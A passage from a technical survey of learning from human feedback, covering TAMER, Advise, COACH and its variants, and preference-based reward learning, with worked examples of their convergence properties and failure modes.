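Generalisation can also upset an order of actions that was already correct. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed an example with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball, and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They taught "stay" with many rapid rewards, which TAMER added into one large signal, and then taught "forward" with the cylinder alone. When they put both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

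Suppose the model predicts a reward of 4 for staying and 3 for driving forward. The teacher then praises staying with a reward of 1, which is 3 less than predicted. If the update corrects half the error, the prediction for staying falls to 2.5, below that for driving forward. So although TAMER needs only the right order, the amount of praise matters, because a teacher can reverse the order by praising a correct action less warmly than before.

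### The first results

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris with nine trainers and on Mountain Car with 19. The trainers knew nothing about the algorithm, and at least a quarter of them in each task could not program. In Tetris, the learners cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learned from a coded reward, reached about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. Methods that searched directly over policies eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines but learned nothing in their first 500 games.

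Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game and said they didn't think they could train the learner to play any better. The policies were fixed from then on, so in that sense the learners had converged. But they scored far below what other methods have reached, even though the trainers' instructions were to get the highest score. The experiment does not show how much of the shortfall came from the simple model and how much from the trainers' judgement.

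In Mountain Car, TAMER learners did better on average over the first five attempts than a version of Sarsa tuned for long-run performance, and about equally well after that. Learners with the five best trainers stayed ahead of Sarsa throughout, while those with the five worst fell somewhat behind it.

These results are historical, and the 66 lines of Tetris and the comparison with Sarsa are weak evidence of what a learner could do today. But the experiments showed that people with no knowledge of the algorithm could use it to train a competent policy within a few games.

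### Labels as evidence

TAMER predicts the strength of the feedback. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, an algorithm that uses only whether the teacher said "right" or "wrong". It has one parameter for the teacher, the consistency C, the probability that a label is correct.

Before any labels arrive, an action is as likely to be right as wrong. If it is right, the teacher says "right" with probability C, and if it is wrong, with probability 1 − C. By Bayes' rule, each "right" therefore multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" divides them by the same factor. Only the difference Δ between the two counts matters, and the probability that the action is right is

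C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, each "right" label multiplies the odds by four. Two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

| Consistency C | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.001 |

At C = 0.5 the teacher's labels are random, so no number of them helps the learner. Below 0.5 the teacher is wrong more often than right, so praise is evidence against an action. The learner can still learn from such a teacher if it knows to reverse the labels.

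If each state has only one correct action, a label on one action is also evidence about the others. Suppose "right" in B has Δ = 2 and "left" has Δ = −1. The "wrong" label on "left" raises the probability that "right" is correct from 0.94 to 0.985 (odds of 64 to 1).

One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected that counting labels turns them into values. Zhang and colleagues list Advise among the methods that treat feedback as reward, while *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes it as guidance that acts on the policy. The second description seems more accurate. A larger Δ means stronger evidence that an action is right, but it does not make the action more worth repeating, so the learner cannot gain anything by going round in a loop to collect more labels.

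Griffith and colleagues argue that if the teacher keeps giving labels and C, the probability that a label is correct, is not exactly 0.5, the labels will eventually identify the optimal policy with probability 1. After n labels, a right action's expected Δ (its positive labels minus its negative ones) is n(2C − 1), which grows without limit when C is above 0.5. The learner's estimate of C need not be accurate. If C is 0.8 and the learner assumes 0.55, it reaches the same policy more slowly. But if C is 0.4 and the learner assumes 0.8, it becomes increasingly certain that the right actions are wrong.

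The argument also holds only if each label is an independent judgement. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) point out in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that a person who misjudges an action once may well do so again. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 combinations of state and action, and always mislabels the same 200. The teacher's consistency is 0.8 overall, but 0 for those 200 and 1 for the other 800. More labels only increase the learner's confidence in the mistakes. It converges to the policy the labels describe, which is not the one the teacher would want if they understood the task better.

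### Simulated and human teachers in Pac-Man

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. The learner received both the teacher's labels and the game's own rewards. It estimated the probability that each action was best, once from the labels and once from its own experience. It then multiplied the two estimates and chose each action with probability proportional to the product.

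Advise did best by a wide margin when every action received a correct label. When only 55% of the labels were correct, they made little difference to Advise, but the three other methods did worse in Pac-Man than with no labels. With correct labels on only a tenth of the actions, Advise still learned faster than without them. In Pac-Man, with labels on half the actions and 80% of them correct, adding the labels to the game's reward worked about as well as Advise, though it sometimes left Pac-Man stepping back and forth between two cells until a ghost approached.

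Cederborg and colleagues then replaced the simulated teacher with 26 people, set C to 0.7, and measured the learner's average score over 1,000 games. Everyone labelled the same videos of Pac-Man, so differences in learning came only from the labels.

| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

People had been expected to do worse than the simulated teacher, which knew one way to win and marked everything else as wrong, including good moves that belonged to other ways of winning. People probably accepted several strategies. Many policies may well satisfy a person's standard, and a learner that treats only one action per state as right may then have to choose arbitrarily between equally good actions.

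Neither experiment tests whether labels alone lead to the teacher's target. Q-learning would eventually have found the best policy on these boards without a teacher, and the human labels helped it reach good scores sooner. This shows that the labels carried useful information about the right actions, but the game's reward could correct any persistent mistakes in them.

### A theorem for perfect labels

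In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analyse the simplest possible labels, which they call "policy feedback". The teacher has a fixed target policy and gives 1 when the learner takes the target action and 0 otherwise. Their policy-gradient algorithm, E-COACH, still adds these labels up as if they were rewards.

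If the labels continue forever, the target policy is feedback-optimal for every γ below 1. A learner that always follows it receives 1 at every step, for a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Any departure from the target k steps ahead replaces γ^k with 0, and later steps can't recover the loss because no step gives more than 1.

To cover learners that get close to the target without matching it exactly, Shah and colleagues prove a bound on how much value is lost on the teacher's actual task:

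0 ≤ V\* − V^π ≤ Wδ.

V\* and V^π are the values of the target policy and the learned policy from the starting state. δ is an upper bound on the difference between the two policies' action probabilities, summed over the actions and then over the states, with each state weighted by its discounted visits under the target policy. W is an upper bound on the size of the values involved.

In the original corridor, reaching Goal gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. Suppose the learner steps right with probability 0.95 in both cells. Its action probabilities then differ from the target's by 0.05 for each action, or 0.1 per cell. The discounted visits are 1 for A and 0.9 for B, so δ = 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. Shah and colleagues define W from values in the starting state, which would make it 0.9. But their proof uses W as an upper limit on Q in every state, and Q reaches 1 in B, so W should be 1. With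 that correction, the bound on the loss is 0.19. The actual loss is about 0.014, so the bound is valid here but very loose.

The theorem assumes that the learner gets close to the target, and the bound shows only that a policy that close is nearly as good. Shah and colleagues show only that E-COACH itself converges to a local optimum or a saddle point (a point that is flat without being a peak). As the example from Bhandari and Russo showed, a local optimum can be a bad policy when states share parameters. Q-learning with a full table does reach the target if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Fixed labels are an ordinary reward function, so the usual convergence theorem applies, and the best actions in the table are those of the target policy.

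### When the labels stop at the goal

Many tasks end, and the stream of ones ends with them. Shah and colleagues' proof does not cover this, but the corridor shows what can go wrong. Suppose the teacher gives 1 for every step right and 0 for every step left, and the feedback stops at Goal. From B, finishing earns 1. Turning back earns 0, then 1 for stepping right in A, and then the learner is in B again. If it does this forever, its return is

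γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²).

This exceeds 1 when γ² + γ > 1, that is, when γ is above about 0.62. The feedback-optimal policy then avoids the goal, even though every label was correct.

The teacher can avoid this by giving 0 for the target action and −1 for any other. A learner that always follows the target then earns a total of 0, whether or not the task ends, and any departure makes the total negative.

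| γ | Finish, labels 1 and 0 | Loop, labels 1 and 0 | Finish, labels 0 and −1 | Loop, labels 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | −1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.37 | 0 | −1.96 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 | 0 | −5.26 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.7 | 0 | −50.3 |

As with a uniformly generous teacher, shifting every label by the same amount changes the ranking of policies only because a run can end. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, Shah and colleagues found that E-COACH and Q-learning both did well with labels of 1 and 0, so a limited test may not reveal the incentive to delay ending the run.

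TAMER never adds labels up, so it has no incentive to delay with either pair of labels, but it too works better with 0 and −1. With labels of 1 and 0, a learner that starts by bumping into the wall in A receives 0, which TAMER ignores. Both predictions stay at 0, and if the learner breaks ties in favour of "left", it will bump into the wall forever. A label of −1 would lower the prediction for "left" and make it try "right". Shah and colleagues say that TAMER succeeds with policy feedback "assuming sufficient exploration", a condition this learner does not meet.

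When the labels are 0 and −1, silence means approval, so a teacher who looks away for a minute is treated as approving of everything in that minute. Cederborg and colleagues' participants were silent about 30% of the time even without instructions about silence. When half of them were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, their labels became less useful, with average scores of 447 and 371 on the two boards instead of 462 and 413. Zhang and colleagues note that a learner has to interpret silence according to the instructions the teacher received, which might recover some of the loss.

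### How steady the labels have to be

With fixed labels and a full table, Q-learning reaches the target in an endless task. If the labels are 0 and −1, it also does so in a task that ends. TAMER and Advise can tolerate some changes in feedback that preserve the order of the actions. If a teacher's praise for stepping right fades from 1 to 0.3 while stepping left still earns −1, stepping right still ranks higher in TAMER's model. If a teacher's consistency drops from 0.9 to 0.6, Advise learns more slowly but still toward the same actions.

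People do not always keep to that order. Some participants in Ho and colleagues' experiment rewarded any step onto the path, even a backward one, so a learner that treated their feedback as labels could not have learned which way to go. The first step of the virtual dog's detour has no fixed C, because the probability of praise depended on what the dog had done before. If a learner using Advise receives ten "right" labels for the detour while it is an improvement, then ten "wrong" labels once it is a habit, Δ returns to 0 and the learner is back to even odds on whether the detour is right. Yet the teacher was informative throughout, first indicating that the detour was better than the old route and then that the learner could do better still.

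## Does it reach the target if feedback compares each action with its current behaviour?

A teacher who praises the detour at first and punishes it later may be comparing it with the learner's current behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues based their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), on this interpretation. It treats the feedback on an action as an estimate of the action's advantage.

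Professional animal trainers learn to give this kind of feedback. They praise a good action less as it becomes routine, and they scale their feedback to the size of the improvement. They also reward a flawed action when it improves on the animal's current behaviour, then punish the same action once the animal has improved. The advantage has all of these properties.

### One standard, changing feedback

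Suppose the learner chooses among three routes home, whose values to the teacher are fixed at 2, 6 and 10. It usually takes one route and tries each of the others 5% of the time. V is the average value of its choices, and a route's advantage is its value minus V.

| Learner's habit | V | Poor route (2) | Middling route (6) | Best route (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% poor | 2.6 | −0.6 | +3.4 | +7.4 |
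| 90% middling | 6.0 | −4.0 | 0 | +4.0 |
| 90% best | 9.4 | −7.4 | −3.4 | +0.6 |
| Always best | 10 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

The teacher praises the middling route at first and criticises it later, although their ranking of the routes stays the same. Praise for the best route falls from 7.4 to 0 as the learner adopts it.

Real feedback doesn't fit this pattern exactly. In the virtual-dog experiment, the detour was already the "alright" dog's habit, so the detour's advantage was 0, yet participants gave it −18.3 on average. They seem to have compared the dog with something better than its current behaviour. COACH's derivation shows why it can tolerate this.

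### Why following the feedback raises the return

COACH is a policy-gradient method. Write θ for the policy's parameters and ρ for the expected discounted return from the starting state. The policy-gradient theorem, which Sutton and colleagues proved, gives the direction in which ρ rises fastest:

∇ρ = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(s,a) Q(s,a)

The outer sum is over states and the inner sum is over actions. The symbol ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each parameter, and d(s) is the discounted number of visits to state s.

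The learner cannot compute these sums, but it can sample from them by acting. Multiplying and dividing each term of the inner sum by π(s,a) turns it into an average over the actions the learner actually takes. After each action, the learner can therefore make the update

Δθ = α f ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

where f is the teacher's feedback. Moving θ along ∇π(s,a) makes the action more likely, so praise strengthens the action and punishment weakens it. Silence (f = 0) changes nothing. Dividing by π(s,a) compensates for the fact that common actions receive more updates than rare ones.

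If f equals Q(s,a) on average, the average update follows the gradient. If the teacher subtracts an amount v(s) that depends only on the state, the inner sum changes by −v(s) Σ ∇π(s,a). This change is 0 because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. The average update therefore still follows the gradient when the feedback is Q(s,a) − v(s), for any v. When v is V, this feedback is the advantage.

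A "softmax" policy gives each action an adjustable preference, and a higher preference makes the action more likely. The average change in each preference is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage. For the learner at the fork that takes the poor route 90% of the time, the average changes are −0.54 for the poor route, +0.17 for the middling one and +0.37 for the best. A harsher teacher who subtracts 5 from all feedback would give the routes −5.6, −1.6 and +2.4, which makes individual updates noisier but leaves their average the same. So the participants who punished a habitual detour could still have taught a COACH learner well, provided they punished worse steps more and better steps less by the right amounts.

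Ordinary actor-critic algorithms have the same structure. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of V that the algorithm uses to judge each action. In COACH the person takes the critic's place, so the learner does not have to estimate rewards or values.

Advantage feedback also removes positive circuits, which are loops that give the learner net praise each time it repeats them. In every state, the average advantage of the learner's own actions is 0 by definition, so a learner that has settled into a loop cannot get net praise from it. The circuits in earlier experiments produced net praise only because the feedback model kept rewarding the loop after the learner had settled into it.

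### What the teacher has to get right

The derivation assumes that Q comes from one fixed return. The teacher doesn't have to write down a reward function or a discount factor, but their feedback must be consistent with a fixed choice of both, even as it changes with the learner's behaviour.

The teacher also has to know how the learner behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the teacher would have to "peer inside" the learner to give exact advantages, and that in practice people estimate its policy by watching it. Some errors in this estimate are harmless. Suppose the teacher at the fork believes that the learner still takes the poor route 90% of the time, when it has switched to the middling one. The feedback is then 3.4 too high for every route, but an error that is the same for every action doesn't change the average update.

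Misjudging what the learner will do after the action is worse, because that changes Q. For example, a learner might still fall most of the time when it takes a shortcut across a narrow bridge. Stepping onto the bridge then has a negative advantage under its current policy, but a teacher who pictures a competent learner crossing might praise the step anyway. This may be good teaching if the learner can soon learn to balance. But if its policy has too few parameters to represent balancing, the praise will lead it to keep stepping onto the bridge and falling.

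Even perfect feedback guarantees only a local optimum. In Bhandari and Russo's example, a single probability sets the policy in both states. Feedback equal to the exact advantage would move that probability towards the wrong end of its range, just as an ordinary reward function does.

### The discount that COACH leaves out

The derivation has a gap because d(s) weights a visit at step t by γ^t, while COACH gives an update at step 10 the same weight as one at step 0. Shah and colleagues conclude that COACH may not converge to the best policy.

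They illustrate the problem with five states in a row, where the learner starts in the middle. Their values fit a reward of 4 and then 10 for going left, and an immediate 10 for going right. With a discount factor of γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. If the teacher's γ is 0.5, the teacher prefers right, by 10 to 9. COACH passes later feedback back to earlier actions through an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that fades by a factor λ at each step. If the teacher gives each step's undiscounted reward as feedback and the trace doesn't fade (λ = 1), going left gets credit for 14 and going right for 10, so the learner goes left even though the teacher prefers right.

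This example is a weaker objection than it seems, because setting λ to 0.5 would credit left with 9 and solve the problem. A teacher who gave advantages would also have already applied the discount when judging the first step. The article is inconsistent about advantage feedback. Its abstract says that COACH can behave suboptimally under all three types of feedback the article studies, including this one, but a later passage says that COACH should converge under it.

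*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) gives a stronger example, in which updates that omit γ^t, as many popular algorithms do, lead towards the worst possible policy. Every run passes through two decisions, and a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action 1 at both. With γ = 0, only the reward for the first decision counts towards the return, and there action 1 is better by 2. At the second decision, action 2 has the higher immediate reward, by 4. On average, the updates from the first decision push the parameter up by 2p(1 − p), and those from the second push it down by 4p(1 − p). The learner therefore approaches a policy of always choosing action 2, which has the lowest possible return. Because of rewards later in the run, this policy is also the worst without discounting, with a total of −99 compared with +99 for the best policy.

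A COACH learner with no trace (λ = 0) would make the same average updates even if its teacher gave exact advantages. But the failure depends on the shared parameter. If the learner could set its probabilities separately at each decision, the missing factor would change only how fast each decision improved.

Shah and colleagues' remedy, E-COACH (the E stands for "episodic"), multiplies the update at step t by γ^t and uses a trace that does not fade. In Nota and Thomas's example, these changes cancel the second decision's updates, so p rises as it should. In the five-state example with γ = 0.5, E-COACH credits left with 9 and right with 10.

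Shah and colleagues prove convergence for E-COACH by adding up its updates over a whole run. With reward feedback, the action at step t receives credit equal to γ^t times the discounted sum of rewards from then on. This averages to γ^t Q(s,a), as the policy-gradient theorem requires. With advantage feedback, each action also receives credit for the advantages of later actions, but those average to 0 under the learner's own policy, leaving γ^t A(s,a). Both kinds of feedback therefore produce the same average update, and existing results on policy gradients imply convergence to a local optimum or a saddle point. The calculation treats the policy as fixed during a run, but E-COACH changes it after every step, so the argument applies to small learning rates.

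The correction has a practical drawback, because it gives feedback late in a run almost no weight. For a robot that makes 30 decisions a second with γ = 0.99, feedback one minute into a run would have a weight of about 0.00000001, so the teacher would have to keep restarting the robot.

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) shows that the update without γ^t converges to a stationary point of the undiscounted return if γ rises slowly towards 1 as the learning rate falls, at least in tasks with a time limit. In COACH, however, γ is part of the teacher's judgement, so a designer cannot simply raise it. Nota also observes that the discounted return rarely reflects what practitioners want in tasks that end. If the teacher cares only about the undiscounted return (γ = 1), γ^t is always 1 and COACH needs no correction.

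### Would Q-learning work with the same feedback?

Nobody seems to have proved whether Q-learning reaches the target under advantage feedback. There is some reason for optimism. Suppose the teacher's comparison were frozen at one policy, with values V. A step from s to s′ with hidden reward r would then receive feedback that averages

r + γV(s′) − V(s).

If we add up these terms along a run with the usual discounting, each γV(s′) cancels the −V(s) of the next step, leaving the true return minus V of the starting state. The learner's actions don't affect V of the starting state, so for γ below 1, frozen advantage feedback has the same optimal policy as the hidden reward function.

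When the learner's behaviour changes, the baseline for feedback changes too, but the table still contains sums based on the old baseline. Suppose a learner in the corridor steps left or right with equal probability, with γ = 0.9. Feedback equal to the exact advantages for this policy would lead the entries in B to 0.209 for stepping right and 0.019 for stepping left. Once the learner always goes right, the correct entries are 0 and −0.19. Both should fall by the same amount, but the learner now updates only the entry for the step it takes. With α = 0.5, four more visits reduce the entry for stepping right to 0.013, below the outdated 0.019, so the learner steps left. The teacher's punishment then corrects the entry for stepping left. The same kind of error can happen again whenever the policy changes.

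Shah and colleagues point out that the policy and the feedback affect each other, so the two have to converge together. They conjecture that lowering the learning rate carefully could stabilise the process. One approach is to update the table quickly and the policy slowly, so that the table has nearly caught up with the feedback before a change in the policy alters the feedback again. *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) presents a convergence proof for such a two-speed scheme, but for ordinary rewards. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the general theory of two-speed algorithms to data in which each sample depends on the previous one, as it does when a learner moves through states. A proof for advantage feedback might use such tools, but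 it would still have to deal with a reward that depends on the policy.

Simulations give mixed results. On Shah and colleagues' 10-by-10 grid, Q-learning appeared to converge under advantage feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues ran each combination of algorithm and simulated teacher 99 times on an 8-by-5 grid, where the learner had to get around a row of six penalty cells to reach a goal.

| Teacher's feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
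|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for the goal and penalty cells only | Worked well | Could fail | Poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Praise for every correct action as well | Fell into positive circuits | Did best | Nearly as good |
| Exact advantages | Struggled for most of training | 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for, so the comparison doesn't settle which one suits people. The program playing the third teacher could also calculate the learner's policy and values exactly, which no person can do. TAMER's failures may be partly due to the simplified version used in this test, which added part of each feedback signal to an action's rating instead of moving the rating towards the signal. Praise for a middling step would then keep counting until enough punishment had cancelled it.

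### A robot and a person with a game controller

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on the TurtleBot, the small wheeled robot from the example in which TAMER unlearned a correct response. Every 33 milliseconds the robot chose one of five actions: move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. A person watched and gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller. The person could not see the image features the robot used to choose its actions.

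The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball, such as following it or backing away when it was near. The other two required combining skills. To teach the robot to drive to a cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and finally gave a single +4 reward. The trace for +1 and −1 halved in under half a second, but the trace for +4 took nearly four minutes to halve, so the single +4 strengthened the whole trip. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

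TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the combined ones. It tended to forget earlier lessons while learning new ones, so the trainer had to repeat them. Weaker praise than before undid lessons with TAMER, but it cannot do so with COACH, which doesn't predict feedback. A reward of 1 makes staying more likely even if the trainer used to give 4, and a learned behaviour doesn't change when the trainer stops praising it.

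The trainer was a co-author who deliberately tapered off praise, and the study reports no success rates. The robot also used a variant of COACH that changes action preferences directly instead of following the gradient of the policy. The study shows that a skilled teacher can use this kind of feedback on a real robot, but it does not test the convergence theorem.

### Deep COACH

COACH's policy on the TurtleBot was a simple function of hand-built image features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that chose actions from the raw image in Minecraft, a 3D video game. They first trained part of the network to compress images, using 10,000 pictures from random play, and then froze that part, so the teacher's feedback had to train only two small layers.

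Two of the paper's authors acted as teachers and could send −1 or +1, or stay silent. They taught the learner to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room and, separately, to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals. Early in the gold-block task, most of the feedback was punishment. In both tasks, feedback became rarer as the learner improved. Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, also learned to reach the block, but it kept stopping while on patrol.

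The original COACH, with a linear policy on the same compressed images, sometimes repeated one action so persistently that no amount of feedback could change it. The update rule helps to explain why, because in a softmax policy one punishment lowers the preference for an action in proportion to 1 minus its probability. An action with probability 0.999 therefore loses only 1/500 as much as one with probability 0.5. When one action is that likely, the learner also rarely tries another that the teacher could praise. Deep COACH counters this with a term that keeps the probabilities close to even.

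Deep COACH departs from the theory in several other ways. The derivation requires the learner to sample actions from its policy, but Deep COACH always takes the most probable action, because teachers found randomly chosen actions hard to judge. Its feedback is also limited to −1, 0 and +1, so it doesn't convey the size of the advantage. At the fork, a learner that usually took the poor route would get the same +1 for the middling route as for the best one.

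Deep COACH also stores feedback and reuses it, which is risky when feedback depends on the policy. The correct feedback for the middling route is +3.4 while the learner mostly takes the poor one, but −3.4 once it mostly takes the best one. Deep COACH reweights old experience according to how the probability of the action has changed, but here that probability was 5% both times, so the outdated praise would be applied at full strength. The similarly named D-COACH, in which the teacher indicates how to adjust an action, has a related problem. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) explains that D-COACH keeps only recent feedback because old corrections can push the policy in the wrong direction. Arumugam and colleagues put no limit on Deep COACH's store. They saw brief lapses late in the patrol task after updates from stored feedback, but they attribute these to the network's tendency to forget,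 and the learner nearly always recovered.

People also make mistakes when giving feedback. In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) randomly flipped some of the feedback to Deep COACH in three simulated tasks. In one of them, balancing a pole on a moving cart, Deep COACH still learned with 40% of the signals wrong, as long as feedback was unlimited. With limited feedback it could fail, and they added a filter that detects and reverses signals that look wrong. The filter needs a small set of correct examples and an estimate of the error rate. The teacher in these tests was a program that gave +1 whenever the learner matched an expert's action and −1 otherwise, regardless of how the learner had been behaving. The results therefore show how well Deep COACH copes with wrong labels, but not how it would cope with an untrained person whose comparisons are only roughly like advantages. Arumugam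 and colleagues also left teachers who do not know the algorithm to future work.

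## Does learning a reward from comparisons settle what is optimised?

At the fork, the teacher's feedback changed with the learner's habit, but the best route always got exactly 4 more than the middling one. A teacher who only had to say which of two routes was better would give the same answer throughout training. The learner could then look for a reward function that explains the teacher's answers and maximise it with an ordinary algorithm.

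### From comparisons to numbers

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of a learner's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. They used the answers to fit a reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each step. The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

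R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips. If the sums are 2 and 1, the formula gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being preferred. If clip 1's sum is higher by 3, the chance is 95%, and if the sums are equal, it is 50%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, estimating the reward gap between two clips from the teacher's choices. If a teacher prefers clip 1 in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. If the teacher prefers it all 100 times, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so we can estimate how much better one clip is only if the teacher's answers sometimes disagree. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

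Predicted preferences depend only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so adding 5 to the reward for every step changes no prediction when the clips are equally long. The comparisons therefore leave a constant undetermined, and in a task that can end, that constant may determine whether the learner finishes or goes round in a loop. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero and removed the endings, so that a robot's fall or a lost game no longer stopped the run. They removed the endings because these give away information about the task, but doing so also keeps the constant from affecting what the learner does.

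### A reward that changes at every refit

Their method runs three processes at once. The learner acts and improves its policy using the current reward model, a person compares clips of the learner's recent behaviour, and the method refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The learner then continues with the updated model.

With 700 human comparisons per task, this method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on most of eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In Qbert the method never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro it beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. One of the researchers used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged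 robot to do backflips.

Even when the teacher's standard stays the same, the reward for a given step changes each time the reward model is refit. The learner then receives shifting rewards, as it would from a teacher who kept changing their mind. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient methods, which work better when the reward changes.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports an experiment in which all the comparisons were collected at the start, which keeps the reward fixed from then on. This worked badly. In Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model was trained only on a beginner's behaviour, so it captured only part of what mattered later. Stopping updates to the reward model early therefore gives the learner a stable reward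 that may be wrong.

The policy-gradient methods they used learn only from recent experience, which makes them slow. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, wanted to reuse old experience, but each stored step carried a reward from an outdated reward model. They therefore recalculated every stored reward each time they refit the model, which considerably improved learning on a simulated four-legged robot. In three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE learned from 1,400 comparisons made by a program that knew the true reward, and it matched the same algorithm trained directly on that reward. The researchers also taught a backflip with 50 comparisons of their own.

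Relabelling works because refitting changes the rewards but not the comparisons. If the teacher's standard has changed, the old comparisons are out of date, and recalculating rewards from them does not help. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) let teachers correct their earlier judgements. The teachers score whole runs from 0 to 10, and the program turns every pair of scores into a comparison, so 40 scores yield 780 comparisons.

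If the standard stays fixed, the refits should get smaller as comparisons accumulate, until the reward is nearly constant. But the process can settle too early. If no clip in the corridor shows the learner entering Goal, the comparisons give no direct evidence about Goal, and the learner may never go there. PEBBLE reduces this risk by having the learner seek out varied states before the teacher makes any comparisons.

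### What are people comparing?

The formula assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward. Suppose every step in the corridor gives a reward of −1 until the learner reaches Goal, with no discounting. One clip shows the learner walking from A to Goal in two steps, and another shows it bumping into the wall twice. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the formula predicts that people will be evenly split, but nearly everyone would prefer the first.

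Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

V\*(start) − [sum of rewards + V\*(end)]

where V\* is the value of a state under an optimal policy. Here V\* is −2 in A, −1 in B and 0 at Goal. The walk to Goal has a regret of −2 − (−2 + 0) = 0, and the clip with the wall has a regret of −2 − (−2 − 2) = 2. If we put minus the regret into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of summed reward, the walk to Goal has an 88% chance of being preferred.

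In another of their examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but the clip ends before it crashes, while another avoids a crash with only a scrape. Summed reward ranks the first car higher because only the second has hit anything yet, whereas regret ranks the second higher.

When outcomes depend on chance, the regret of a step is the negative of its optimal advantage, A\*(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s). Buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins. COACH compares an action with the learner's current behaviour, whereas A\* compares it with the best behaviour. At the fork, A\* is −8 for the poor route, −4 for the middling one and 0 for the best, whatever the learner usually does. People who judge by regret therefore give consistent comparisons as the learner improves, provided they know the best behaviour. If the learner found a better route the teacher had never thought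 of, the teacher's judgements of the old routes might change.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the hidden one. Comparisons based on summed reward can fail to do so in three situations:

- If the teacher always picks the clip with more reward, the answers reveal the order of the sums but not how far apart they are.
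- If runs can differ in length, the undetermined constant can change which policy is best.
- If each clip contains only one step, the answers reveal nothing about the discount factor.

These proofs assume that teachers follow one model or the other exactly. To find out which model describes real people better, Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a grid world. The regret model predicted people's answers better than the summed-reward model, and the reward functions learned with it led to policies that fitted people's interests better. The task involved no chance, so the experiment does not show whether people would rate a winning lottery ticket poorly.

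### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most systems still assume that people judge by summed reward. If people judge by regret instead, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage function, A\*, and the learner then maximises its sum as if it were reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) analyse the consequences of this mistake in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*.

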